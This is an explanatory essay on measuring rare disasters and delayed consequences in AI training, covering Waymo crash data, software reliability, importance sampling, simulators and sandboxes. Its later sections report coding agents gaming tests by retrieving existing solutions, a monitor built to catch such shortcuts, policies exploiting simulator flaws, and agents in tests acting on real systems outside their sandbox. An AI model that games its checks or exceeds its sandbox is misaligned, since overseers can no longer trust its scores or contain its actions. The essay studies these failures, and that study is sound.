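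Waymo's driving record is long enough to rule out chance as the explanation for its lower injury numbers. Its percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58. The result could still depend on which human drivers Waymo chose for the comparison. The company raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

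The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with police records from the same cities (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). From the reports of 736 crashes that Waymo and other companies had filed with the government, the researchers kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes.

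| | Waymo's own figures | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | up to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer | no separate comparison |
| Fatal crashes | no separate figure | none |

The close agreement on injuries is good evidence, since the two comparisons handled unreported crashes differently. But only the institute's analysis is independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies wrote the crash reports. Teoh and colleagues point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and no improvement in Austin, where the sample was small.

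The absence of fatal crashes is much weaker evidence. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would be in about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of being in none.

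Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's count would have to be zero or one to be statistically significantly lower, and a fleet with half the human risk would have a count that low only about 20% of the time. So Waymo's mileage could be enough to detect a very large reduction in fatal crashes, but probably not a moderate one.

A long record can also span changes to the system, but the rule of three assumes that p stays the same. Waymo's total combines every version of its software, and Waymo drove more than a third of the miles in the first half of 2026 alone. If an update that year had introduced a new flaw, the earlier miles would be no evidence against it. The same problem arises in training, where every update changes the policy.

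### Software that must almost never fail

Safety engineers reached the same limit decades earlier with aircraft. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's control systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued for reasons like this that testing could not establish this level of reliability in software.

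A popular way around the problem is to have separate teams write two programs for the same job. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the failures may coincide much more often. Showing that they don't would take as much testing as showing that a single program is extremely reliable.

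The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit in terms of belief. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the software run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After a program has run for a thousand hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another thousand without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run for another billion is about one in a million. An engineer can reasonably be more confident, for instance because the program is simple or because somebody has proved parts of it correct. But then most of the confidence comes from those reasons, and the test adds little.

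### What training does with a loss it hasn't seen

A regulator who can't establish that a system is safe can at least refuse to approve it. A training algorithm takes a missing disaster at face value. Suppose a model can act in two ways. Policy X earns 1.00 in every episode. Policy Y earns 1.01, but once in a million episodes it also loses 100,000. Its true average is

1.01 − 100,000/1,000,000 = 0.91

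so X is clearly better. But in 100,000 episodes of Y, the chance that the loss never appears is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. In that case Y's average is 1.01, and training prefers it. If the loss appears once, Y's average falls to about 0.01, which makes Y look far worse than it is. No run of this length gives an average close to the true 0.91.

Y is the better choice only if the loss occurs less than once in 10 million episodes, because only then is the expected loss smaller than the extra 0.01. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million episodes without a loss, almost six times as many as in DeepSeek's entire run.

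The problem is worse when the model has many policies to choose from. Suppose it could adopt any of ten policies like Y, each with a different hidden flaw. After 100,000 episodes of each, about one of them will have revealed its flaw, and the other nine will still look better than X. If that one is rejected, the model will move to one of the other nine. A version of the discharge rule that skips a safety check can easily be a policy like Y, because skipping the check saves a little time every day and matters only on the rare night when something goes wrong.

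The original GRPO recipe adds a problem that more experience doesn't solve, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four of X and four of Y, and no loss occurs. The average score is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so each Y attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each X attempt gets −1. A 1% difference in score has become a strong push towards Y. Now suppose one of the Y attempts loses 100,000. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as for a loss of 10, because the standard deviation grows with the loss. The other seven attempts, including three of Y, each get +0.38.

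Only one such group in 250,000 contains a loss, and all the others push the model towards Y, so training would favour Y however long it ran. Without the division, the losing attempt's advantage would be about −87,500. But trainers usually cap the size of each update to keep training stable, and the cap also removes most of the difference between a bad result and a catastrophe.

### Near misses

One reply is to count near misses, which are more common than disasters:

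P(disaster) = P(near miss) × P(disaster | near miss)

The first factor comes from the system's own record and the second from older experience. With driverless cars, for example, injury crashes can serve as the near misses. In the police records that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in about 68 crashes with non-fatal injuries for every fatal crash. Waymo's cars were in 14 crashes with non-fatal injuries in 50 million miles. If the same ratio applied to them, they would have about 0.2 fatal crashes over that distance, or 0.4 per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 for human drivers.

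This is far more informative than the absence of fatal crashes, but it depends on the ratio. The ratio may be too high for Waymo, because about half of the company's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes kill fewer people. It could also be too low if the software had a rare fault that made a car fail to brake at full speed, which would cause deaths without first causing many injuries. Waymo gives a similar reason for counting deaths and serious injuries together. If it counted only the injuries, a technology that caused mostly deaths would look much safer than it was.

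The number of near misses is also a surrogate, so rewarding a model for keeping it low creates the same problem as rewarding it for few readmissions.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

Another reply is to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from the size of the worst events so far. Engineers who design flood defences have perhaps a century of water levels, but need to know how high the river will rise once in a thousand years. According to extreme value theory, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of only three kinds of curve. Engineers can fit the curve to the highest floods on record and extend it to rarer ones.

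*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models. A developer might test a model on a thousand requests for dangerous information, see it refuse them all, and then release it to people who send billions of requests. By the rule of three, 900 refusals without a failure are still consistent with up to 300 dangerous answers in the next 90,000 requests.

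Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, learn more from each test request by measuring the probability that it produces a dangerous answer. A single refusal doesn't show whether that probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. The researchers can estimate it by sending the same request many times, or calculate the chance of one specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

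They then look at the riskiest requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, they find that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

with constants c and k that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a chance of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves with every further factor of ten, the riskiest request in 10,000 will succeed one time in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 one time in ten. A test of a thousand requests can thus warn of a danger that would probably not have appeared in it.

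Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled requests instead of the riskiest ten. In a smaller test that used the model's full answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

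The method improves greatly on counting failures, but Jones and colleagues checked it only for jumps of up to about a thousandfold, far less than the jump from a thousand test requests to billions of real ones. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. They note that this may not hold, because people who want dangerous information change their requests in response to what the model does.

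The method also concerns outputs. A program can recognise a dangerous answer by looking for a keyword, and a developer can send the same request 500 times, but the hospital can't repeat a night to measure how close it came to disaster.

### Disasters without precedent

Both replies work only if disasters continue a pattern already visible in smaller events. Suppose Y loses 10 once in a hundred episodes, 100 once in a thousand and 1,000 once in ten thousand. Anyone who extended the series would expect a loss of 100,000 once in a million. Training would work without this forecast, because the small losses alone would soon pull Y's average below X's.

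The original Y gives no such warning. It scores exactly 1.01 in every episode until the loss, so its record contains no near misses to count and no series to extend. A policy Z that always scores 1.01 and has no hidden loss would produce the same scores as Y in 90% of runs of 100,000 episodes. In those runs, any method that uses only the scores must either accept both policies, which lets in the catastrophe, or reject both, which also rules out every harmless policy with a record of that length.

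Real records contain more than one number per episode, so they may hold other clues, depending on what causes the disaster. A great flood has much the same causes as a small one, and many fatal crashes are ordinary crashes at higher speed, so an analyst can learn something about these rare events from the common ones. But when a disaster has a cause that has never operated before, the record covers only other causes. Extreme value theory doesn't help here, because it assumes that unseen events come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

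A catastrophe can arise from very unusual circumstances. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise, and the car then dragged her. The ordinary collisions in Cruise's record were a poor guide to what its software would do with a person trapped under the car. Teoh and colleagues count this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless-car programmes.

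The discharge rule has this kind of flaw too. If single readings sometimes went missing, a few patients with fevers would go home by mistake, and a nurse might notice. But if the network delivers every reading until one night when it delivers none, no smaller disaster comes first, and the years of discharges before that night would not reveal the flaw. The hospital could find it in a minute by running the rule on a record with the temperature missing, if somebody thought to try it.

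## Which obstacles can a simulator or a software sandbox remove?

A simulator is a model of how the world responds, in which a system can try actions without affecting the world. Running the discharge rule on a made-up record with the temperature missing is a very small simulation. A complete and correct simulator would let the hospital remove all four obstacles. Given a patient's condition and a discharge date, it would simulate the next 30 days, using random draws for chance events, and report whether the patient caught an infection, returned to the hospital or died.

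### What a perfect simulator can do

Delay is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a simulator can run faster than the world. If simulating 30 days for every patient in a round takes one second, a thousand updates require waiting about 17 minutes instead of 82 years.

The program can supply the missing counterfactual by returning to the morning of the discharge and sending the same patient home under the other rule. Computers generate random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Reusing the seed can therefore expose the patient to the same germs and the same bad luck in the second run, so that only the rule differs. The two runs give both of the patient's potential outcomes, while the real hospital can observe only one.

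Replaying patients also makes small effects easier to detect. A real trial would need 96,000 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 3.0% to 2.7%, because the two groups contain different people. In a replay, a patient who lives under both rules or dies under both adds almost no noise to the comparison. Suppose the new rule saves four patients in a thousand and kills one. The outcome then differs for 0.5% of patients, and the death rate falls by 0.3 percentage points. With the same significance level and power as before, the hospital would have to simulate about

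n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 − 0.003²) / 0.003² ≈ 4,400

patients, each of them twice.

A simulator's averages are easier to check than its predictions for single patients. A real trial provides only averages, so two simulators could both match those averages and still make different predictions about which patients the new rule would kill or save.

For tail events, an analyst can make the rare event common in the simulator and then correct for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the network that carries the temperature readings fails one night in a million, and a flawed version of the rule then kills 50 patients. The analyst sets the simulator to make the network fail one night in a hundred. Each failure gets the weight

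(1/1,000,000) / (1/100) = 1/10,000

which is the same ratio of probabilities that off-policy evaluation uses. In 10,000 simulated nights there will be about 100 failures and 5,000 deaths. After weighting, they count as half a death in 10,000 nights, or 0.00005 per night. The true figure is 50 deaths in a million nights, which is the same. Without the change, the simulator would have had to run for about 100 million nights to produce 100 failures.

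The same correction would fix the training run that selected policy Y, which earns 1.01 per episode but loses 100,000 once in a million episodes. If the simulator makes the loss happen once in a hundred episodes, 100,000 episodes will contain about 1,000 losses, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Y's average then comes out between 0.90 and 0.92 almost every time, close to the true 0.91 and below X's 1.00. The simulator makes the loss more frequent and the weighting makes it smaller, so training can learn from a loss of 10 once in a hundred episodes instead of 100,000 once in a million.

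To use importance sampling, the analyst must know how often the event really happens, because that number goes into the weight. The event must also be possible in the simulator. For example, if nobody programmed the network to fail, it will not fail no matter how many nights are simulated.

A program removes entanglement when it holds every other cause fixed. The hospital can test both rules in the same simulated flu season with the same shortage of nurses. The program can also avoid interference by comparing whole worlds. In the example of the ten hotels, a trial at five of them showed that the higher price lost 1,600 per hotel. A simulator could run the whole town once with every hotel charging 100 and once with every hotel charging 110, and would find the true gain of 280.

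### From Go to the road

People can write a perfect simulator for the board game Go because the rules determine everything that can happen on the board. A win in a program that applies those rules is therefore a real win. The program can finish a game in seconds that would take two people an afternoon, and it can return to any position to try another move. Training against it rewards the actual outcome, which is a large part of why computers learned to play Go better than any human.

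Driving is harder to simulate because it involves other people. Engineers can calculate quite accurately how a car brakes on a dry road, but not whether the driver in the next lane will cut in. At best, they know how often drivers cut in.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a simulator in which the cars around the vehicle under test brake, accelerate and change lanes about as often as drivers do in recordings of ordinary traffic. This makes crashes extremely rare. On a simulated two-lane highway, one driving system crashed once in about 6.3 million tests of 400 metres each.

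To get more crashes, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise dangerous moments and to make one nearby car more likely to do something hostile at such a moment, such as cutting in. All the other cars continue to drive normally. Each test then gets the weight

weight = product over all moments of (natural probability / altered probability)

For example, suppose a driver would cut in at a certain moment one time in 10,000, and the network raises this to one time in ten. A crash that follows gets a weight of 1/1,000. Multiplying many such weights ruined the evaluation of the 20-day drug plan, where every day added another factor. Here nearly all the factors equal one, because the network leaves most moments unchanged.

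With the altered traffic, the driving system crashed about once in 312 tests, roughly 20,000 times as often as before. If every crash had the same weight, estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence would take about 30 crashes, or about 9,300 tests. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 tests because their crashes had very different weights, and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate the estimate. Ordinary simulated traffic would have required 190 million.

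| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

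In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated cars as if they were on the track too. The paper's claim of testing up to 100,000 times faster comes from these rows, but their results are harder to check. For the short highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic, and the rates of each type of crash agreed with the weighted estimates. The same comparison for the track tests would require driving a real car through 25 million tests, which nobody could do.

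Such a check is valuable because importance sampling can fail without visible signs. When Feng and colleagues trained the network in a more standard way, it produced more and more crashes during training, yet the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. This can happen when the altered traffic rarely produces some of the crashes that matter. Those crashes would have had large weights, so an estimate that misses them is too low but looks precise.

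The estimates also apply only to the simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left out factors such as weather. They call their method unbiased because its average result equals the crash rate in the simulator's natural traffic. Whether that rate matches the one on real roads depends on the recordings and on what the simulator leaves out.

Feng and colleagues used the method to test driving systems and left its use for training them to later work. But their own network had to learn from rare events, so their results give some evidence about training. In one experiment, they trained a network to cause crashes and discarded every moment when no crash was near, which removed 99.3% of the data. The network learned from what was left, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

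### Rare events on request

Waymo (2026) takes a different approach to rare events. Its Waymo World Model, announced in February, generates the camera images and laser measurements that a car would receive in a given situation. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large number of videos that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and Waymo shows examples with a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation.

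The model can also replay a recorded drive with a different action. If a Waymo car gave way to another vehicle, engineers can test whether it could have safely gone first. This supplies the missing counterfactual, but part of it is necessarily a guess, because the recording only shows what the other driver did when the Waymo car gave way. The model has to generate what that driver would have done otherwise.

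A simulated encounter with an elephant can't help estimate the overall crash rate as the weighted crashes do, because nobody knows how often a Waymo car will meet an elephant, and so how much weight to give the result. The simulation can still reveal that the car does something dangerous, and engineers can fix that fault without knowing how often the situation would arise. Similarly, the hospital may not know how often its network fails, but if a simulated failure sends every patient with a fever home, the rule needs correcting.

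In its announcement, Waymo gives no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match real ones. It says that long scenes are harder to simulate than short ones because they take more computing and their quality is difficult to keep stable.

### Simulators made of language

Training an AI agent to use websites raises the same practical problems on a smaller scale. Real websites respond slowly, some actions on them are irreversible, and most offer no way to reset them. Since 2025, several groups have therefore used language models to simulate websites. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button, and a second model predicts what the website would show next.

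In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents in such a simulator, called DreamGym. The simulator also provides the reward, because it determines at the end whether the agent has succeeded. They tested three language models on shopping tasks (WebShop), household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) and tasks on realistic websites (WebArena). The table gives average success rates over the three models, all trained with GRPO.

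| Task | 80,000 real steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The agents in the middle column never acted in the real environments during training, but their simulator was trained on recordings of real interactions. Simulated practice worked about as well as real practice on WebShop and somewhat worse on ALFWorld. In both, adding a small amount of real practice after simulated practice gave the best results. Simulated practice helped most on WebArena, where real practice is hardest to arrange, although the success rate there remained low.

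*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the idea to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and search engines. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the simulator on more than ten million recorded interactions. An agent that practised in 4,000 simulated office-style environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the scores were only 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the improvement came from the better simulator.

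The Qwen team can also create rare events by writing an instruction. In one example, the simulated computer has only two gigabytes of free disk space, so a software package downloads normally but then fails while unpacking. An agent might run on a real machine for a long time before encountering this fault.

In another experiment, the instructions made a simulated search engine return incomplete results, so the agent had to keep looking. This agent scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. Yet language models imitated search worse than any other environment. The best simulator scored 37.8 out of 100 for how well its responses matched real ones, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Agents even improved at real searches after practising in entirely fictional worlds.

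These agents were learning to search persistently, a skill that is useful whether or not the results they practice on are true, just as a pilot can learn emergency procedures over an imaginary city. The hospital, however, needs a simulator to show whether more patients would die under the new rule, so a fictional death rate would be worthless.

A simulator can score consequences only if it keeps track of them. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The computer may display nothing in response, but if the agent tries to open the file ten steps later, it should get an error. A language model that only continues the conversation can easily overlook the deletion, because nothing on the screen recorded it. The paper's simulator keeps a separate list of what is currently true and updates it after every action.

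Some developers have a model skip the process and predict the final score. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) does this for agents that write research code, where running each attempt is slow and expensive. The predicted score replaces the real one in the training loop. This removes the wait, but the paper acknowledges that the predicted score can differ from the real result.

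### Real software in a sandbox

For tasks on a computer, developers can often run the real software instead of simulating it. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. Because nobody has to model the software, its immediate response to an action is correct. When the agent deletes a file, the file is gone, and any program that needs it fails exactly as it would outside the sandbox.

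The computer company Tencent trained an agent this way for office work, as *UI-Mate* (2026) describes. The agent sees the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. When it finishes, a program inspects the final state of the machine, such as its files, databases and settings, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Every such verifier has to satisfy two conditions:

R(starting state) = 0 and R(goal state) = 1

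An agent could earn the reward by doing nothing if the starting state passed the check, and it would get no reward for doing the task correctly if the goal state failed.

Both conditions are necessary, but a bad verifier can meet them. Suppose the task is to raise the price of a room from 100 to 110 in a spreadsheet. A verifier that only checks whether the file has changed would reject the starting state and accept the goal state, but it would also accept a file with the wrong price. Tencent's developers therefore test each verifier on two further states: a plausible but incorrect result, such as the new price in the wrong row, which it should reject (a check for false positives), and a correct result that the agent could have reached another way, which it should accept (a check for false negatives).

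The sandbox largely removes these obstacles. Checking a result takes seconds, and no other user interferes. Developers can start many copies of the same machine from the same state, so the training algorithm can directly compare several attempts at one task. They can also deliberately create a full disk or a lost connection. Tencent's developers discard attempts that failed because of an infrastructure fault. Their trained agent completed 41.0% of the tasks in the company's own office benchmark, up from 23.3% for the model it started from.

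A sandbox can include some later consequences. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding agent handles a series of requests, each building on the code it wrote before. Most checks re-test earlier features as well as the new one, so an agent that breaks old work to finish a new request fails the step. Careless code can lower the agent's score several steps later. But someone has to write the requests in advance, and a real software company doesn't know what its customers will want next year.

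### When the agent outgrows the check

A final-state check also doesn't show how the agent reached that state. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines this problem in rewards for coding agents. Its verifiers run tests on the finished code. Like Tencent's, each verifier must reject the original faulty code and accept the code after the known repair. An automated review of one model's attempts found that in 4.3% of them the agent had retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training would reinforce retrieving solutions.

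The team added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, files and network connections and penalises known shortcuts. After each period of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three coding benchmarks.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
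| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model without the monitor, because it passed more often. But the improvement in the first row is probably somewhat overstated. The monitor that shaped the training was also used to identify shortcuts, so any trick it missed would count as honest work.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from such experiments, and from a more general argument, that no fixed reward function stays effective as the agent improves. Any verifier a developer can build only approximates what people want, and a more capable agent finds more cases where the score differs from that aim. Developers therefore have to keep improving the verifier along with the agent.

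This claim doesn't hold for every reward. Winning remains a good reward in Go however strong the player becomes, because winning is the aim itself. The argument is much stronger for rewards that only approximate the aim, such as passing a set of tests. The experiments support it for coding agents, but they can't show that every improved verifier will fail in turn.

### What stays outside

Suppose the agent that raised the price of a room also has to email 400 regular guests about it. At the end of the episode, the verifier confirms that the price in the spreadsheet is 110 and that 400 emails are in the outbox, then returns 1. A tactless email would earn the same reward as a considerate one, because the sandbox has no guests who could read it and book elsewhere. The episode also ends after a few minutes, while a real hotel would find out the next month how many guests had left.

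A better verifier can check a little more. For instance, it could use a language model to judge whether the emails are polite, but it would still be judging only the output. The sandbox reproduces how the software responds, but not how the guests do.

Developers also choose tasks to suit the sandbox. According to *The Verification Horizon*, researchers rewrite tasks to fit a verifier, drop those that are hard to score automatically, or score only some aspects of the result. High sandbox scores therefore come from tasks in which consequences outside the machine matter less than usual.

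A sandbox may also fail to contain the agent. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in tests had acted on real systems belonging to other organisations. When containment fails, the score leaves out the real consequences of the agent's actions, because a final-state check inspects only the machine inside the sandbox.

The hospital would still benefit from a sandbox. It could install the new discharge rule on a copy of its record system, cut off the temperature readings and see within minutes whether the rule sends patients with fevers home. It could repeat this test for every device that supplies data to the rule. But the copy contains only records, so it can't show how many patients would die after discharge. To estimate that, the hospital would have to add a model of what happens to people after they go home, built from what it already knows about them.

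## When does a simulator's answer stop being true of the world?

The hospital's model would simulate each patient at home one day at a time, and on any day it could diverge from what would really have happened.

### How errors grow with length

Suppose the simulator goes wrong on each step with a probability of at most e, meaning that it moves to a state that the real world would not have reached. By step t it has had t chances to do so, so the probability that it has gone wrong is at most t × e. If each step of a run is worth between 0 and 1, the average error at step t is also at most t × e. Over H steps the errors add up to

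e × (1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ e × H²/2

With e = 0.001, the value of a 100-step run could be off by 5 out of 100, and the value of a 1,000-step run by 500 out of 1,000.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced a bound of this kind, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case. Adding up t × e overstates the error because a run that has already gone wrong can't go wrong a second time. The largest possible error is

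H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e

or 4.8 out of 100 and 368 out of 1,000. A simulator is this bad only if all its errors are permanent and point the same way, for instance if patients who would really stay well have a small chance each day of entering a decline from which nobody recovers. Many errors do less harm, because a simulated temperature that is wrong on Monday may be right again on Tuesday. Still, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this growth is why some researchers keep their simulated runs under about ten steps.

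The hospital needs to know only whether each patient is alive on day 30. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the error for a single final result is at most H × e. With 30 daily steps and e = 0.001, this bound is 3 percentage points, as large as the death rate itself. An error of 0.001 per step is large here because a patient's average risk of dying on any given day is also about one in a thousand. To guarantee that the simulator ranks a rule with 2.7% deaths ahead of one with 3.0%, the hospital would need e to be below about one in 20,000. A larger e might still give the right ranking, since errors that affect both rules equally cancel out.

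*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that too many problems are attributed to the accumulation of errors. Errors grow with the number of steps in almost every method that learns from single steps, and the problem is more likely the single-step error itself. The lemma requires that error to be small in the situations the new policy leads to, but the hospital's records mostly cover situations the old rule led to.

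### Training favours the simulator's mistakes

A policy can score well in a simulator because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its value. Training reinforces both kinds of policy, because the score doesn't distinguish them. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that scores best in a simulator can therefore fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error in the value of a single policy, because the simulator may overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

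In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player for a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, and then trained the player entirely inside the network's predictions. In early experiments, the player learned two tricks that don't work in the real game. It found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games, and when a fireball did start to form, the player could make it vanish by moving in a certain way.

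They then trained players in versions of the simulator with different amounts of randomness. The score is the number of time steps the player survives.

| Randomness of the simulator | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so there was nothing to learn. More randomness made the simulator harder to exploit, and the best player beat the public leaderboard's top score of 820. But anyone who chose by the simulated score would have picked the worst player. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right setting because the real game is also software, so they could test each player in it 100 times.

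*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a safe simulator as one that never reverses the real ranking of two policies. A simulator can meet this definition without being accurate. For example, one that halved every death rate would still be safe, because the ranking of the policies would stay the same.

A simulator can fail this test even when its errors don't accumulate. One fitted to the doctors' archive would match the records perfectly and still rank the two discharge days wrongly, because the archive doesn't include which patients looked frail. A policy trained in that simulator would choose day three, the more dangerous day.

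### What a simulator has to be checked against

No comparison with that archive would expose the mistake. The hospital would need outcomes from patients whose discharge day the doctors did not choose. The central problem with simulating consequences is that somebody has to check the simulator against real outcomes, which come late, don't show what would have happened otherwise, seldom include disasters and have many causes. Simulation moves these obstacles from training to checking, where some are much easier to tolerate than others.

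Using a simulator makes delay far less serious. Training on real deaths requires a 30-day wait for every update, but with a simulator the hospital waits only when it checks the resulting rule on real patients, however many updates came before. It could train in the simulator, test the rule on real patients, correct the simulator and start again. Ten rounds would take about ten months.

The missing counterfactual is harder to deal with. A randomised trial can estimate a rule's average effect, but its precision depends on its size. This limits how closely even a perfect simulator can be shown to agree with reality. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the limit as 1.645 times the standard error of the real trial. With 1,000 patients under each rule, that is about 1.2 percentage points, four times the 0.3-point improvement the hospital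 is looking for. With 48,000 under each rule, it is about 0.18 points. Checking a simulator's prediction of a small effect therefore takes about as many patients as measuring the effect directly. The simulator reduces the number of patients the hospital needs only if the hospital goes on to use it for rules it hasn't tried, on the assumption that the simulator is equally accurate for them.

For rare events, a sandbox can show what the rule does when the network fails, but not how often the network will fail. The hospital's record is too short to check the simulator's failure rate, and it probably won't reveal a kind of failure the designers left out.

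Comparing a simulator's prediction with the real outcome is an ambiguous test, because other causes also affect the outcome. If the simulator predicts a 3.0% death rate and the hospital records 3.4%, the simulator may be wrong, or a bad winter may have raised the rate. If the two figures agree, two errors may have cancelled out. Comparing randomised groups removes most of this ambiguity, but only if the groups are large.

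The whole argument is weak where physics determines what happens. An engineer can brake a car from the same speed a hundred times in an afternoon. Each result arrives in seconds, the runs serve as one another's counterfactuals, and little else affects the outcome. The laws that fit those runs also apply at speeds nobody has tried. The argument is also weak where real data are dense, as in weather forecasting, where meteorologists can check every forecast against the next day's readings from thousands of stations.

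There is strong reason to doubt a simulator's answers about institutions and markets. Nobody can repeat a bank panic a hundred times to test them. People also change their behaviour when a policy changes, so patterns in old records may not survive the new policy, an objection the economist Robert Lucas raised to economic models in 1976. No country has had one AI agent set the price of every hotel room, so the designers of such an agent would have no earlier case to check their simulator against. For any unprecedented event, confidence in the simulator has to come from confidence in its parts.

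### Simulated people

Much of what happens in a hospital or a market depends on how people behave, and researchers have tried to simulate that behavior with language models. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions in that person's place. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, the agents in the original study matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

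In a revised version, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it each person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview. It matched 72.8% of answers, while people repeated 79.5% of their own. With only demographic facts it matched 60.4%, barely more than the 59.3% it would get by always giving the most common answer. But the extra information didn't help it predict choices in economic games played for real money, where the average error was 0.29 with the information and 0.27 without it, compared with 0.21 when people played again.

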